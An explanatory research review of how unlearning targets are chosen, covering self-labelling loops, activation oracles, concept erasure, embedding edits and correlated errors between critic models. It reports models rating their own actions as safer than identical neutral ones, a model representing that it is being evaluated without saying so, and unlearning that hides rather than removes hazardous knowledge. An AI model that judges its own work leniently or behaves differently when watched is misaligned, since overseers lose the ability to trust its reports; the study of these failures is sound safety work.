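Asano, Kozuno and Baba (2025), in *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning*, got repeated self-labelling to work with just 50 true labels. A language model sorts texts into a "yes" pile and a "no" pile, and the 50 labels are used to estimate how much of each pile is really "yes". A second model trains on the piles, with a correction for these proportions, and then re-sorts all the texts. The process runs for five rounds in total.

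The corrected method improved accuracy over the rounds on social-media posts about Covid, patents for green plastics and molecules that might bind to a protein. When OpenAI's GPT-4o criticised and revised its own answers instead, its accuracy rose slightly on the posts but fell on the patents and molecules. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, gained nothing from revision on any of them. The corrected method made little progress on spotting fake news, where the first labels were only about 60% accurate, though it did improve on molecule labels that were about 55% accurate.

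The correction is simple algebra. Say that 80% of pile $A$ and 30% of pile $B$ are really "yes", and write $P_+$ and $P_-$ for how often each sort of text appears among true "yes" and true "no" texts. Then

$$P_A = 0.8P_+ + 0.2P_-, \qquad P_B = 0.3P_+ + 0.7P_-$$

and solving for $P_+$ gives

$$P_+ = 1.4P_A - 0.4P_B$$

The two piles are enough to show what a typical "yes" text looks like, even though both are mixed. But the algebra assumes that the "yes" texts in pile $B$ are the same sort as those in pile $A$, only fewer. A blind spot breaks this assumption. If a selector puts every medical fact in pile $B$, then $P_A$ is zero for medical facts and the formula makes $P_+$ negative. The correction would then treat medical content as a sign that a text does *not* belong on the list. With 50 true labels, this method can repair random errors, but it could make a systematic error worse.

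### The closest that unlearning has come

No published experiment seems to have let a model revise its own unlearning targets over several rounds and then scored the result independently. Kim and colleagues set their lists before any unlearning, as do Xie and colleagues. In the closest work, *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues use the model's own confident answers as extra targets during unlearning.

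Suppressing one answer makes others more probable, because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1. Much of the probability the target loses goes to paraphrases of it. Suppose a model gives the exact target 90% of the time, a paraphrase 8% and a wrong answer 2%. If unlearning cuts the target to 10% and the other two stay in the same ratio, the paraphrase rises to 72%. Li, Wang and colleagues call this the squeezing effect.

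One example is a question about which language the fictitious author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in. The original answer was that she writes in English to reach a global audience. Negative preference optimisation reduced the probability of that answer from 0.98 to 0.06, which looks like success, but the unlearned model still answered, "She mainly writes in English."

One version of the method adds the model's current most probable words at each position to the unlearning target, and the other samples whole answers from the model and unlearns those too. Both versions balanced forgetting against preserved ability better than earlier methods on three benchmarks, including TOFU and WMDP. This is evidence that updating the targets from the model's current outputs can find residual content that a fixed list of answers misses.

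But people still supply the questions. Someone asked about an author's language, so the method can find a new way of saying that she writes in English. If nobody asks about a woman's health, the model never produces an answer about it to suppress. *Leak@k*, which also adds answers as it runs, uses a separate metric to choose them. Neither method tests whether a model would eventually identify a topic it had left out from the start.

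### Where the analogy breaks down

In self-training, a wrong pseudo-label makes the model more likely to repeat the error. A fact omitted from a forget set produces no update, so the model should retain it about as strongly as before, apart from any general damage to the model. In this respect, repeated unlearning looks safer than repeated self-training.

Squeezing is one exception, since it can strengthen an omitted paraphrase. But it gives no reason to expect that suppressing a woman's address would strengthen the memory of her diagnosis, because the diagnosis answers a different question. A more serious exception arises if the developer uses the selector to sort a pool of text and puts everything it didn't flag into the retain set. Training then preserves each omission, much as training on a wrong pseudo-label reinforces the error. ELM does something similar on text that it scores as no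 more typical of an expert than of a novice.

Later rounds may also go worse because unlearning damages the model's ability to choose what to forget. This is easiest to see when the model chooses by using the skill it is losing. Xie and colleagues had a model build the forget set by picking out people's names, then made it unlearn how to recognise them. A second list from the edited model would have missed most of the names. It is less clear how much this matters for separate facts, since forgetting a woman's address needn't stop a model from recognising that her diagnosis is private.

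A developer can avoid this decline by using a frozen copy of the original model to select the targets. The copy would not get worse or better. When *Co-rewarding* took its labels from a frozen copy, their accuracy stayed nearly flat. The copy would also keep its blind spots, and it could not detect which facts the edited model still held.

False inclusions build up over rounds of unlearning, but wrong pseudo-labels need not, because a mislabelled photograph stays in the dataset and the classifier can relabel it in the next round. Asano and colleagues rely on this when they re-sort every text. Once unlearning removes a fact, the edited model can't reassess it, and only a saved copy of the old weights can restore it. If a selector wrongly flags 5% of 2,000 harmless facts in each round, independently each time, one round removes 100 of them and three rounds remove about 285.

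Flagging the same target again has a cost as well. Kim and colleagues point to earlier studies in which repeated unlearning of half-forgotten material needlessly damaged what the model should have kept. Plain gradient ascent is prone to this because it acts on the logarithm of a target's probability $p$, and

$$\nabla \log p = \frac{1}{p}\nabla p$$

The factor $1/p$ is about 1.1 when the probability $p$ is 0.9, but 100 when it is 0.01. The method may therefore push harder against a fact as the model retains less of it. The weighting in negative preference optimisation reduces this problem, so the damage from repetition depends partly on which unlearning method is used.

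### Three rounds of an invented loop

A made-up example shows how the selector's own count can mislead a developer. Suppose a model holds 1,000 facts that should be removed. In each round, its selector has an 80% chance of flagging each of 900 of these facts, and it never flags the other 100. Assume that every flagged fact is fully erased, that erasing one fact doesn't affect any others, and that the selector never flags a fact that should stay. After three rounds of unlearning, the selector makes one more pass to check what is left.

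In one version, the selector keeps its 80% chance of flagging each of the 900. In the other, each edit weakens the selector, so that chance falls from 80% to 40%, then 20%, and then 10% at the final check. The selector never detects any of the 100 in either version.

| Stage | Steady selector: flagged | Steady selector: facts left | Weakening selector: flagged | Weakening selector: facts left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
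| Round 1 | 720 | 280 | 720 | 280 |
| Round 2 | 144 | 136 | 72 | 208 |
| Round 3 | 29 | 107 | 22 | 186 |
| Final check | 6 | 107 | 9 | 186 |

With the steady selector, repetition does a lot of good. It reduces the number of facts left from 280 to about 107, because most of the first round's omissions were bad luck and another pass catches them. But the selector's count falls by more than 99%, from 720 to about 6, when only 89% of the facts have gone. Nearly all of those that remain belong to the blind spot. After $t$ rounds the number left is

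$$100 + 900 \times 0.2^t$$

and the selector can detect only part of the second term. More rounds will bring its count as close to zero as the developer likes, without removing any of the 100.

The weakening selector leaves about 186 facts in the model but reports only about 9. A developer who saw only the final checks would think the two models were almost equally clean, although one still holds 79 more facts than the other.

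The developer could try to estimate the misses from how quickly the counts fall. Ecologists do this with fish, using successive catches from the same stretch of river. If the chance of flagging a fact is the same in every round, the first two counts, $n_1$ and $n_2$, give an estimated total of

$$\frac{n_1^2}{n_1 - n_2}$$

For the steady selector, the estimate is $720^2/576 = 900$, which includes every fact that the selector missed by chance but none of the 100 that it can't detect. For the weakening selector, the estimate is $720^2/648 = 800$, because the selector's decline has the same effect on the formula as having fewer facts to find.

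## Does reading a model's internals avoid the gaps in what it says?

If a model never names a kind of content, asking it again won't help. A developer could instead look for targets in the model's activations, as CRISP and KIF do. This would help if the model holds the missing content in a form that some tool can read. But such tools are usually trained on the same model and may have gaps of their own.

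### What activations hold that answers omit

A model may withhold an answer because the question sounds dangerous. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary test with 129 two-choice questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When a statement before each question suggested that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. The researchers then turned down one internal feature connected with refusal, and accuracy rose to 93%. Anyone who saw only the model's answers to the harmful-sounding prompts would have concluded that it didn't know the material.

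Unlearning can produce the same mismatch. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that had unlearned the cybersecurity part of WMDP, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), gives some of the figures. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers, instead of having it pick a letter. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had got right before. Two of the methods had shifted the activations for cybersecurity questions in a common direction. Removing that shift raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

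These are failures of erasure, since the developers had already chosen cybersecurity as the target. But they show that a model's internal state can contain much more than appears in its answers. To choose targets from that internal state, a developer needs a tool that finds content nobody has asked about.

One candidate for reading a model's internals is the natural language autoencoder, introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). One language model describes an activation vector in words, and another tries to rebuild the vector from only that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, which pushes the descriptions to carry information about the activations. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed that the model sometimes represented being under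 evaluation without mentioning it in its text, and other methods supported these findings.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) came closer to target selection in *Persona Vectors*. They took a trait such as sycophancy, averaged a model's activations over responses that showed it, and subtracted the average over responses that did not. The difference is a direction in the model's activations, and training examples that lie far along it tend to push the model towards the trait. The method flagged some examples that a language-model judge had passed, including requests for romantic role-play, which were associated with sycophancy. So activations can reveal examples that a model misses when it judges the text. But the method starts from a description of the trait, so it produces no vector for a trait that nobody has described.

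### An oracle that cannot name one word

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions in plain English about another model's activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the activations of the model it reads can make it worse at reading one particular thing.

All their models were versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They first fine-tuned copies, called subjects, to play a game in which the model has a secret word it must not say. The words were leaf, moon, wave, flag and book. Cooperative subjects learned to give clues, while strict subjects also learned to refuse when someone tried to extract the word. For each word and style of play, they trained one subject only on the game and another on an equal mix of the game and ordinary conversation, which made 20 subjects.

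The oracles were further copies of the original Qwen3-8B, so none had learned to keep a word secret. They all trained on the same questions in the same way, and differed only in which model supplied the activations. One used activations from the original model, and the others used activations from a subject with a secret word.

To test an oracle, Bersia and Gaintseva recorded a subject's activations halfway through its layers while it replied to a prompt. They inserted these into the oracle and asked it, "What is the secret word in this text?" The prompts included requests for a hint, attempts to trick the subject into revealing the word, instructions to think about the word silently, and unrelated tasks such as sums. In another condition, they fixed the subject's reply as a neutral phrase like "I understand", so the oracle could not work out the word from clues there.

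The table shows the average results for cooperative subjects that had trained only on the game.

| The oracle trained on activations from | Named the exact word | Named the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A subject with a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A subject with the same word | 35% | 51% |

The first row supports reading activations, because the subjects rarely revealed the secret word in their replies. But an oracle scored 23 percentage points lower if it had trained on a subject with a different secret word, and a further 36 points lower if the word was the same. Strict subjects were harder for every oracle and the differences were smaller, but training on a subject with the same word still gave no reliable advantage.

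An oracle may simply get worse at reading whichever subject it trained on. To test this, Bersia and Gaintseva made a new subject that held both "leaf" and "moon", and measured the probability each oracle gave to each word. These are the results when the subject gave a hint.

| The oracle trained on activations from | Probability of "leaf" | Probability of "moon" |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 0.060 | 0.320 |
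| A subject hiding "leaf" | 0.011 | 0.239 |
| A subject hiding "moon" | 0.069 | 0.143 |

The leaf and moon oracles each had the larger gap on their own word. Compared with the oracle trained on the original model, the leaf oracle gave "leaf" 82% less probability and "moon" only 25% less. The moon oracle gave "moon" 55% less and "leaf" slightly more. Bersia and Gaintseva write that the moon oracle gave "moon" a lower probability than "leaf", but in their figures it is higher. "Moon" was the easier word for every oracle, so the effect is clear only in comparison with the original model's oracle.

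### Was the word still inside the oracle?

Bersia and Gaintseva argue that an oracle that fails to name a word still holds the information but doesn't turn it into an answer. They trained a linear probe on a late layer of the leaf oracle to identify which of five words a subject was hiding. When subjects gave hints, the probe was right 93% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the oracle trained on the original model and 20% for guessing. They also converted the same layer's activations directly into a ranking of the vocabulary. For the subject hiding "leaf", that word had a median rank of 8,788 in the leaf oracle, 68 in the moon oracle and 3 in the oracle trained on the original model.

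The probe result is weaker than it looks. A five-way probe can identify "leaf" by elimination if the other four words leave a trace and "leaf" does not. The probe may also have learned to identify individual subjects, because activations from the same subjects appear in both its training and test data. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this second problem for their probes of the subjects, and it seems to apply to their probes of the oracles too.

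An intervention gives better evidence. For each oracle trained on the same word as its subject, the researchers removed the training's changes to six consecutive layers at a time. Removing the changes to layers 18 to 23, in the middle of the network, made the secret word 1.5 to 3 times as probable. This could hardly happen if no information about the word had reached those layers. Removing the changes to the first six layers reduced the probability to almost zero, probably because the oracle could no longer read activations at all.

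The failing oracles' confidence was not noticeably low either. On hints from the subject hiding "leaf", the leaf oracle gave its top guess an average probability of 0.86, but gave "leaf" only 0.28. The oracle trained on the original model averaged 0.80 for its top guess and 0.63 for "leaf". A developer who checked only the low-confidence answers would probably have missed the problem. Confidence also became a poor guide to mistakes in the work on pseudo-labels.

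### How close this is to an inherited blind spot

Of the studies considered so far, this one is the closest experimental model of a selector that takes on a blind spot from the model it examines. The oracle has a gap around one particular piece of content but still reads other words fairly well, and it gives wrong answers with confidence. The researchers chose the secret words themselves, so they can check the oracle's answers against an outside standard.

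A plausible explanation is that the secret word is a constant part of the training activations. Suppose every activation is the sum of two vectors,

$$h_i = u_i + c$$

where $u_i$ depends on the text and $c$, the trace of the secret word, is always the same. The correct answers to the training questions depend on $u_i$ and almost never on $c$. The oracle therefore gains nothing by reporting $c$. If $c$ makes "leaf" more likely as an answer to unrelated questions, the oracle gains by learning to suppress it. Bersia and Gaintseva did not test this explanation directly. One test would be to make the secret word the right answer to a few of the training questions and see whether the gap closes.

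The explanation also limits how far the result applies to unlearning. A woman's diagnosis probably affects a model's activations only when the text concerns her or her illness, so it would not be a constant in the oracle's training. A habit that affects nearly everything a model writes, such as flattery, is much closer to being one. A developer who wanted a model to unlearn flattery might therefore get a poor list of targets from an oracle trained on that model.

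The experiment involved no unlearning, and no oracle went through repeated rounds of selection. The subjects were trained to hide a word, whereas a selector may miss a fact only because the model seldom produces it. The study also used only one base model and five common nouns. It shows that a tool for reading activations can acquire a specific gap from its training, but not how often this would happen to an unlearning selector.

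The experiment suggests a remedy, which is to train the oracle on a model that lacks the content. The original Qwen3-8B had no secret word, and the oracle trained on it did best. Developers can do this for content learned in fine-tuning, because they usually have the earlier version. It is much harder for knowledge from pre-training, such as hazardous biology, because there is no earlier version without it.

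### Removing a direction

Researchers had met a simpler form of this problem when they tried to erase a property from a representation. Word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, pick up stereotypes from their training text. An early remedy was to find the direction separating words such as "he" and "she" and remove it from words that should be neutral. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that most of the bias survived. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". A classifier could still tell which words had carried a male or female stereotype.

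Another approach trains a network against a classifier that predicts the information to be removed. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Elazar and Goldberg trained a network to encode text while a classifier was trained to predict traits of the writer, such as gender or age, from the encoding. The network learned to reduce the classifier's accuracy to chance. But a new classifier trained on the finished encodings predicted the traits at well above chance, which showed that the network had not removed all the information about them.

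In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) made the removal more thorough with iterative nullspace projection. They train a linear classifier to detect the property, remove the direction it uses, and train a new classifier on what remains, repeating until no linear classifier does much better than chance. Information can survive even then, as a small example shows.

Suppose a model represents four facts about a person, two medical and two not, as points in two dimensions. The average of the medical points is (1, 0) and the average of the others is (−1, 0), so the direction between them is $d = (1, 0)$. The projection removes the part of each vector $h$ that lies along $d$, as KIF's edit does at full strength.

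| Fact | Before | After | Second coordinate squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical 1 | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | 4 |
| Medical 2 | (1, −2) | (0, −2) | 4 |
| Other 1 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Other 2 | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | 1 |

Before the projection, the sign of the first coordinate identifies the medical facts perfectly. Afterwards only the second coordinate, $y$, is left. A standard linear probe estimates the probability that a fact is medical as

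$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(wy + b)}}$$

and training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to reduce the error. With $t = 1$ for a medical fact and $t = 0$ for any other, the slope of the error with respect to $w$ is the sum of $(p - t)y$ over the four facts. At $w = b = 0$, every $p$ is 0.5 and the slope is

$$-0.5(2 - 2) + 0.5(1 - 1) = 0$$

The slope with respect to $b$ is also zero. Since the error has only one minimum, training stops at this point, and the probe gives every fact a 50% chance of being medical. A nonlinear probe can classify every fact correctly by labeling it medical if $y^2$ is above 2.5.

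Even a linear rule can do better than the trained probe here. A hand-set threshold that calls a fact medical when $y$ is above 1.5 gets three of the four answers right. Complete removal would require that no threshold in any direction beats chance. The two groups would then have the same distribution, and no probe of any kind could separate them.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) turned the linear part of this into a theorem in *LEACE*. If the average representation is the same for every value of a label, no linear probe trained with a standard convex loss can do better than one that ignores the representation. Their method reaches this state in a single step while changing the representation as little as possible on average:

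$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W (h - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average representation and $W$ rescales the data so that every direction has the same spread. $P$ keeps only the directions in which the rescaled data vary with the label, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. In the example, the formula gives exactly the projection in the table.

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes and only the labels used in the calculation. The second limit matters more for blind spots. If a selector labels a woman's address and workplace as private but her diagnosis as harmless, LEACE removes the difference between those two groups. The diagnosis may remain readable as a medical fact because the selector did not label it for removal.

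### Knowledge in the embeddings

A method can also miss knowledge by searching the wrong part of the model. Most methods for erasing a concept edit the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks that seem to store many of a model's facts. But Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) argue in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* that part of the knowledge is also in the embeddings, the vectors a language model first converts tokens into.

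Their method, EMBER, edits the embeddings of a small number of tokens. For a subject such as Harry Potter, it takes 300 sentences from relevant Wikipedia pages and 300 from Wikipedia in general. It then breaks down the embeddings of the tokens in these sentences into shared features, so that words such as "Harry" and "Hogwarts" may have a feature in common. EMBER keeps the features that are concentrated in tokens found only in the Harry Potter sentences. A language model checks that the tokens behind each feature really fit the subject, and EMBER subtracts the features that pass:

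$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in F_C} Y_{i,t}\, z_i$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, $F_C$ is the set of features linked to the subject, $z_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $Y_{i,t}$ is how much of that feature the embedding contains. The strength $\delta$ is usually more than 1, because removing slightly more than the measured amount often works better.

Suslik and colleagues tested this on 18 subjects, including the Second World War and cannabis. After erasure, they trained each model on a few paragraphs about the erased subject and gave it multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. Llama-3.1-8B recovered to between 70% and 76% with earlier methods, but to only 35% with a combination of EMBER and a related edit to the MLPs. The choice of what to subtract mattered. Before any retraining, Llama scored 45.8% with EMBER alone and 76.9% with random noise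 added to the same embeddings instead.

The results were less favourable when the models had to write their own answers. Adding EMBER to CRISP raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on the erased subjects from 2.1% to 10.1%, and Llama's from 4.8% to 10.8%. Accuracy on similar subjects that the models should have kept also rose, from 41.9% to 69.1% on Gemma and from 43.4% to 56.0% on Llama. CRISP alone seems to have suppressed a much wider range of knowledge than necessary.

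EMBER also has gaps, because it edits only tokens that appear in the sentences about the subject and not in the general ones. An everyday word with a special meaning in the subject, such as "order" or "stone" in Harry Potter, will probably appear in both sets and go unedited. Facts about a person's health that need no medical vocabulary would be hard to target for the same reason.

### Directions shared with harmless knowledge

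Even when a developer knows exactly which fact to remove, the model's internal response to it is a poor definition of the target. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) gives the example of unlearning that the capital of France is Paris. The model can become less likely to answer "Paris" by losing that fact, the meaning of "capital", or the tendency to predict a name after "is". In the paper's test, unlearning the Paris fact weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much as it weakened the Paris fact itself.

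The cause is that most of the activations for one fact are the same as those for many others. CIR removes the common part before it calculates each update. It collects the activations that enter each MLP and finds their average, along with the main directions in which they vary. It then projects all of these out:

$$a' = a - \langle a, m\rangle m, \qquad a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \langle a', v_i\rangle v_i$$

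Here $a$ is an activation vector, $m$ is the direction of the average, and the $v_i$ are the main directions of variation. Sondej and Yang used 24 of these directions for activations and 36 for the gradients that flow back through the network during training. This is the same kind of projection as in the earlier example, where LEACE removes the target direction from the representation. CIR uses it for the opposite purpose, removing the shared directions from the update and leaving the representation's general content in place.

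This made unlearning much harder to reverse. Sondej and Yang unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity facts in Llama-3.1-8B, then retrained the model on 80% of them and tested it on the other 20%. The drop in accuracy left after this attack was more than 30 times as large with CIR as with Circuit Breakers, the best method they compared it with. CIR also did about a thirtieth as much damage to general performance. Their explanation is that an attacker can repair shared directions by training on related facts that also use them. Across 50 unlearning runs, the unlearning achieved before general performance had worsened by 0.1% survived the attack, while later unlearning was mostly reversible.

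Unlearning was also more thorough when the penalty applied to the model's intermediate representations rather than its final output. A penalty on the final output stopped the model from recalling a harmful answer but not from recognising it in a multiple-choice question. Penalties on intermediate representations removed both abilities.

CIR's precision is useful to a developer when the list is complete, but it makes an incomplete list riskier. CIR deliberately removes most of the overlap through which forgetting could spread, so a fact missing from the list is more likely to survive.

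CIR also uses frequency to identify what is irrelevant. Sondej and Yang got the best results when they calculated the common directions from the forget set itself. If every text in that set concerned one woman's health, a direction that meant "medical fact about this woman" might be among the most common. CIR would then leave that direction intact, though it would still target what distinguishes one medical fact from another. This risk resembles the oracle's missing word, because both systems discount whatever is always present.

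### What a sparse autoencoder leaves over

CRISP and several other methods choose their targets from the features of a sparse autoencoder, which approximates an activation $h$ as a sum of learned directions:

$$h = \sum_i f_i d_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. A selector that ranks features has no access to anything in $\varepsilon$. For example, an autoencoder with no constant and just two features, one for the first coordinate and one for the second, reproduces the activation (3, 1, 2) as (3, 1, 0), which accounts for 10/14, or 71%, of the vector's squared length. If the third coordinate represents a diagnosis, neither feature will detect it, and setting both to zero leaves it unchanged.

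A good autoencoder may reproduce most of an activation and still miss a rare topic, since rare content adds little to its total error. Even content it reproduces may not have a feature of its own. If one feature covers both ordinary and hazardous virology, the selector must either omit the hazardous material or wrongly include the ordinary material.

Sparse autoencoders have also had disappointing results in practice. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made research on them a lower priority after negative results on applied tasks, according to a post listed in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. In one of those tasks, ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests better than probes restricted to an autoencoder's features. Suslik and colleagues found autoencoders unsuitable for embeddings and used matrix factorisation instead, though this also leaves an error term that EMBER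 does not edit.

Some researchers now propose doing without autoencoders. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a working hypothesis from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that a network's own neurons are much easier to understand than most of the field had assumed. Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

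Using neurons directly avoids the autoencoder's error term, but someone still has to choose which neurons matter. Shone and Dunlap chose them with either a similarity search or a Claude agent, which worked from automated descriptions of the neurons and the passages that activated them most. EMBER similarly has a language model approve its features. A method can therefore start from activations and still depend on a model's judgement of text when choosing targets, and the activations will not correct a blind spot in that judgement.

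### How far developers rely on these tools

Anthropic, which has done much of this research, uses tools that read a model's internals but does not depend on them. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why the company's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand neural networks completely to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Methods that rely on a model's written output are therefore likely to miss more over time. Lindsey judges that tools for translating activations into text are already useful in monitoring but not reliable enough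 to be a primary line of defence.

That judgement concerns monitoring for misbehaviour, where a tool can be valuable if it catches even some cases that other methods miss. Listing every unlearning target is harder, because any kind of content the list misses stays in the model. Natural language autoencoders have one advantage over activation oracles, which is that their training penalises some omissions. If a description leaves out something that varies from one activation to the next, the vector rebuilt from it will be less accurate. But the network that rebuilds the vector can learn to add anything constant itself, so the description need not mention it. Both kinds of tool could fail to report a trait present in everything the model writes.

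## Does an outside critic or a group of models find what the model misses?

An external critic is a person, a classifier or a separate model that judges what the selector missed or wrongly included. It helps only if it has information the selector lacks, and different critics have different information. A tool trained on a model's activations can inherit gaps from that model.

| Critic | What it can add | What it cannot supply |
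|---|---|---|
| People who label examples | What the request is meant to cover | Which details the model memorised |
| A trained classifier | Many such labels, applied to more text than people could read | Categories that its labels left out |
| A stronger model | More knowledge of the subject and its branches | Facts that appear only in the other model's training data |
| A peer model | A different training history, and so perhaps different gaps | Whatever both training histories left out |
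| Several models voting | A check on each member's chance errors | Whatever most of the members miss |

A stronger model that has never come across the woman in the earlier example can still notice that the list contains nothing about her health, and prompt the model being unlearned with a question about it. That may be enough to bring out her diagnosis, because the model tested with CONFS answered nearly every direct question about its fictitious authors, even though it named only 38% of the facts unprompted. This won't work for facts that the model fails to recall even when asked.

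A trained critic can notice what people miss. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained language models to criticise code that other models had written. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, and they found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. They also invented some bugs. Omissions are probably harder to find than bugs, because a list that leaves out a woman's health may contain no faulty line.

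### Asking the same model again

The cheapest critic is the selector itself, given its own list to check. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested how well models correct an error depending on whose error it appears to be. He put the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. For instance, a user might write that 1 + 1 is 3, or the model's reply might begin that way. Everything else stayed the same. His measure compares how often the model reached the right answer in the two cases:

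$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

A model that recovers from 80% of a user's errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason before answering. These models were evidently able to correct many of the errors they left in their own replies.

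Tsui traces this to training data in which assistants rarely correct themselves. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and reasoning models had little or none of it. Leading models now reason before they answer, so this weakness probably matters less than it did in 2025.

Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made themselves and presented them to the models as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Moving a list to a fresh conversation can therefore stop a model from passing over errors because they are its own, but it may still miss most of them.

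Models can also be lenient when judging their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate actions presented as their own as safer and more correct than identical actions presented neutrally. The effect was strongest for actions the model had just generated. This could be a problem for any method in which a model writes text and then judges whether it is harmful enough to unlearn.

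### When two reviewers miss the same facts

Using a different model avoids this leniency, but the second model may still miss the same facts. Suppose two reviewers each miss a share $m$ of the facts that should go. The correlation $r$ between their misses is the covariance divided by the variance, which is $m(1-m)$ for each reviewer:

$$r = \frac{P(\text{both miss}) - m^2}{m(1-m)}$$

Rearranging gives

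$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + r\,m(1-m)$$

If each reviewer misses 20% of the facts, the share that both miss is 4% when the correlation between their misses is $r = 0$, 12% when $r = 0.5$ and 20% when $r = 1$. At $r = 0.5$, the second reviewer still finds 40% of the facts that the first missed.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the general form, in which the reviewers have different error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$:

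$$P(\text{both err}) = p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

A more independent reviewer can increase joint misses if it is less accurate. Replacing one of two reviewers that each miss 20% with one that misses 40%, and whose misses have a correlation of only 0.25 with the other reviewer's, raises the joint misses from 12% to 12.9%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured these quantities in 15 open models that judged whether fixed claims were true. They used simple probes to read the judgements from the models' activations, then compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. With one type of probe, the average correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged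 from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from the same family.

Using probes to read two models' activations, instead of reading their text, reduced joint errors from 13.3% to 9.1% because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were still at least as correlated as the errors in the models' text, so reading the internals of two models does not make them independent critics.

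A moderate correlation can also conceal a complete blind spot. Take the selector from the invented loop, which has an 80% chance of flagging each of 900 facts and never flags another 100. It misses 280 of the 1,000. Now add a reviewer that never flags the same 100 facts but is otherwise independent. Together they miss 36 of the 900 and all of the 100, or 13.6%. The correlation is

$$r = \frac{0.136 - 0.28^2}{0.28 \times 0.72} \approx 0.29$$

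A developer might find 0.29 reassuring, although the second reviewer has found none of the facts in the blind spot.

### How alike language models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same developer agreed more when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even those with different developers and architectures.

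These percentages describe which wrong answer two models choose when both are wrong. They are not values of $r$, which depends on how often both models are wrong about the same item.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adjusts for the agreement expected between accurate models because both are often right. If two models were each 90% accurate and their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they match on 91% instead, they score 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. The paper's own measure, CAPA, is similar but counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities that models give to each answer.

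Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. They also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others, and every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. A critic that resembles the selector may therefore approve the selector's list too readily.

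Whether two models share a developer is a poor guide to how similar their errors are. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. The benefit came from pairing a model that was reluctant to give a verdict with a decisive one, though the experiment was small.

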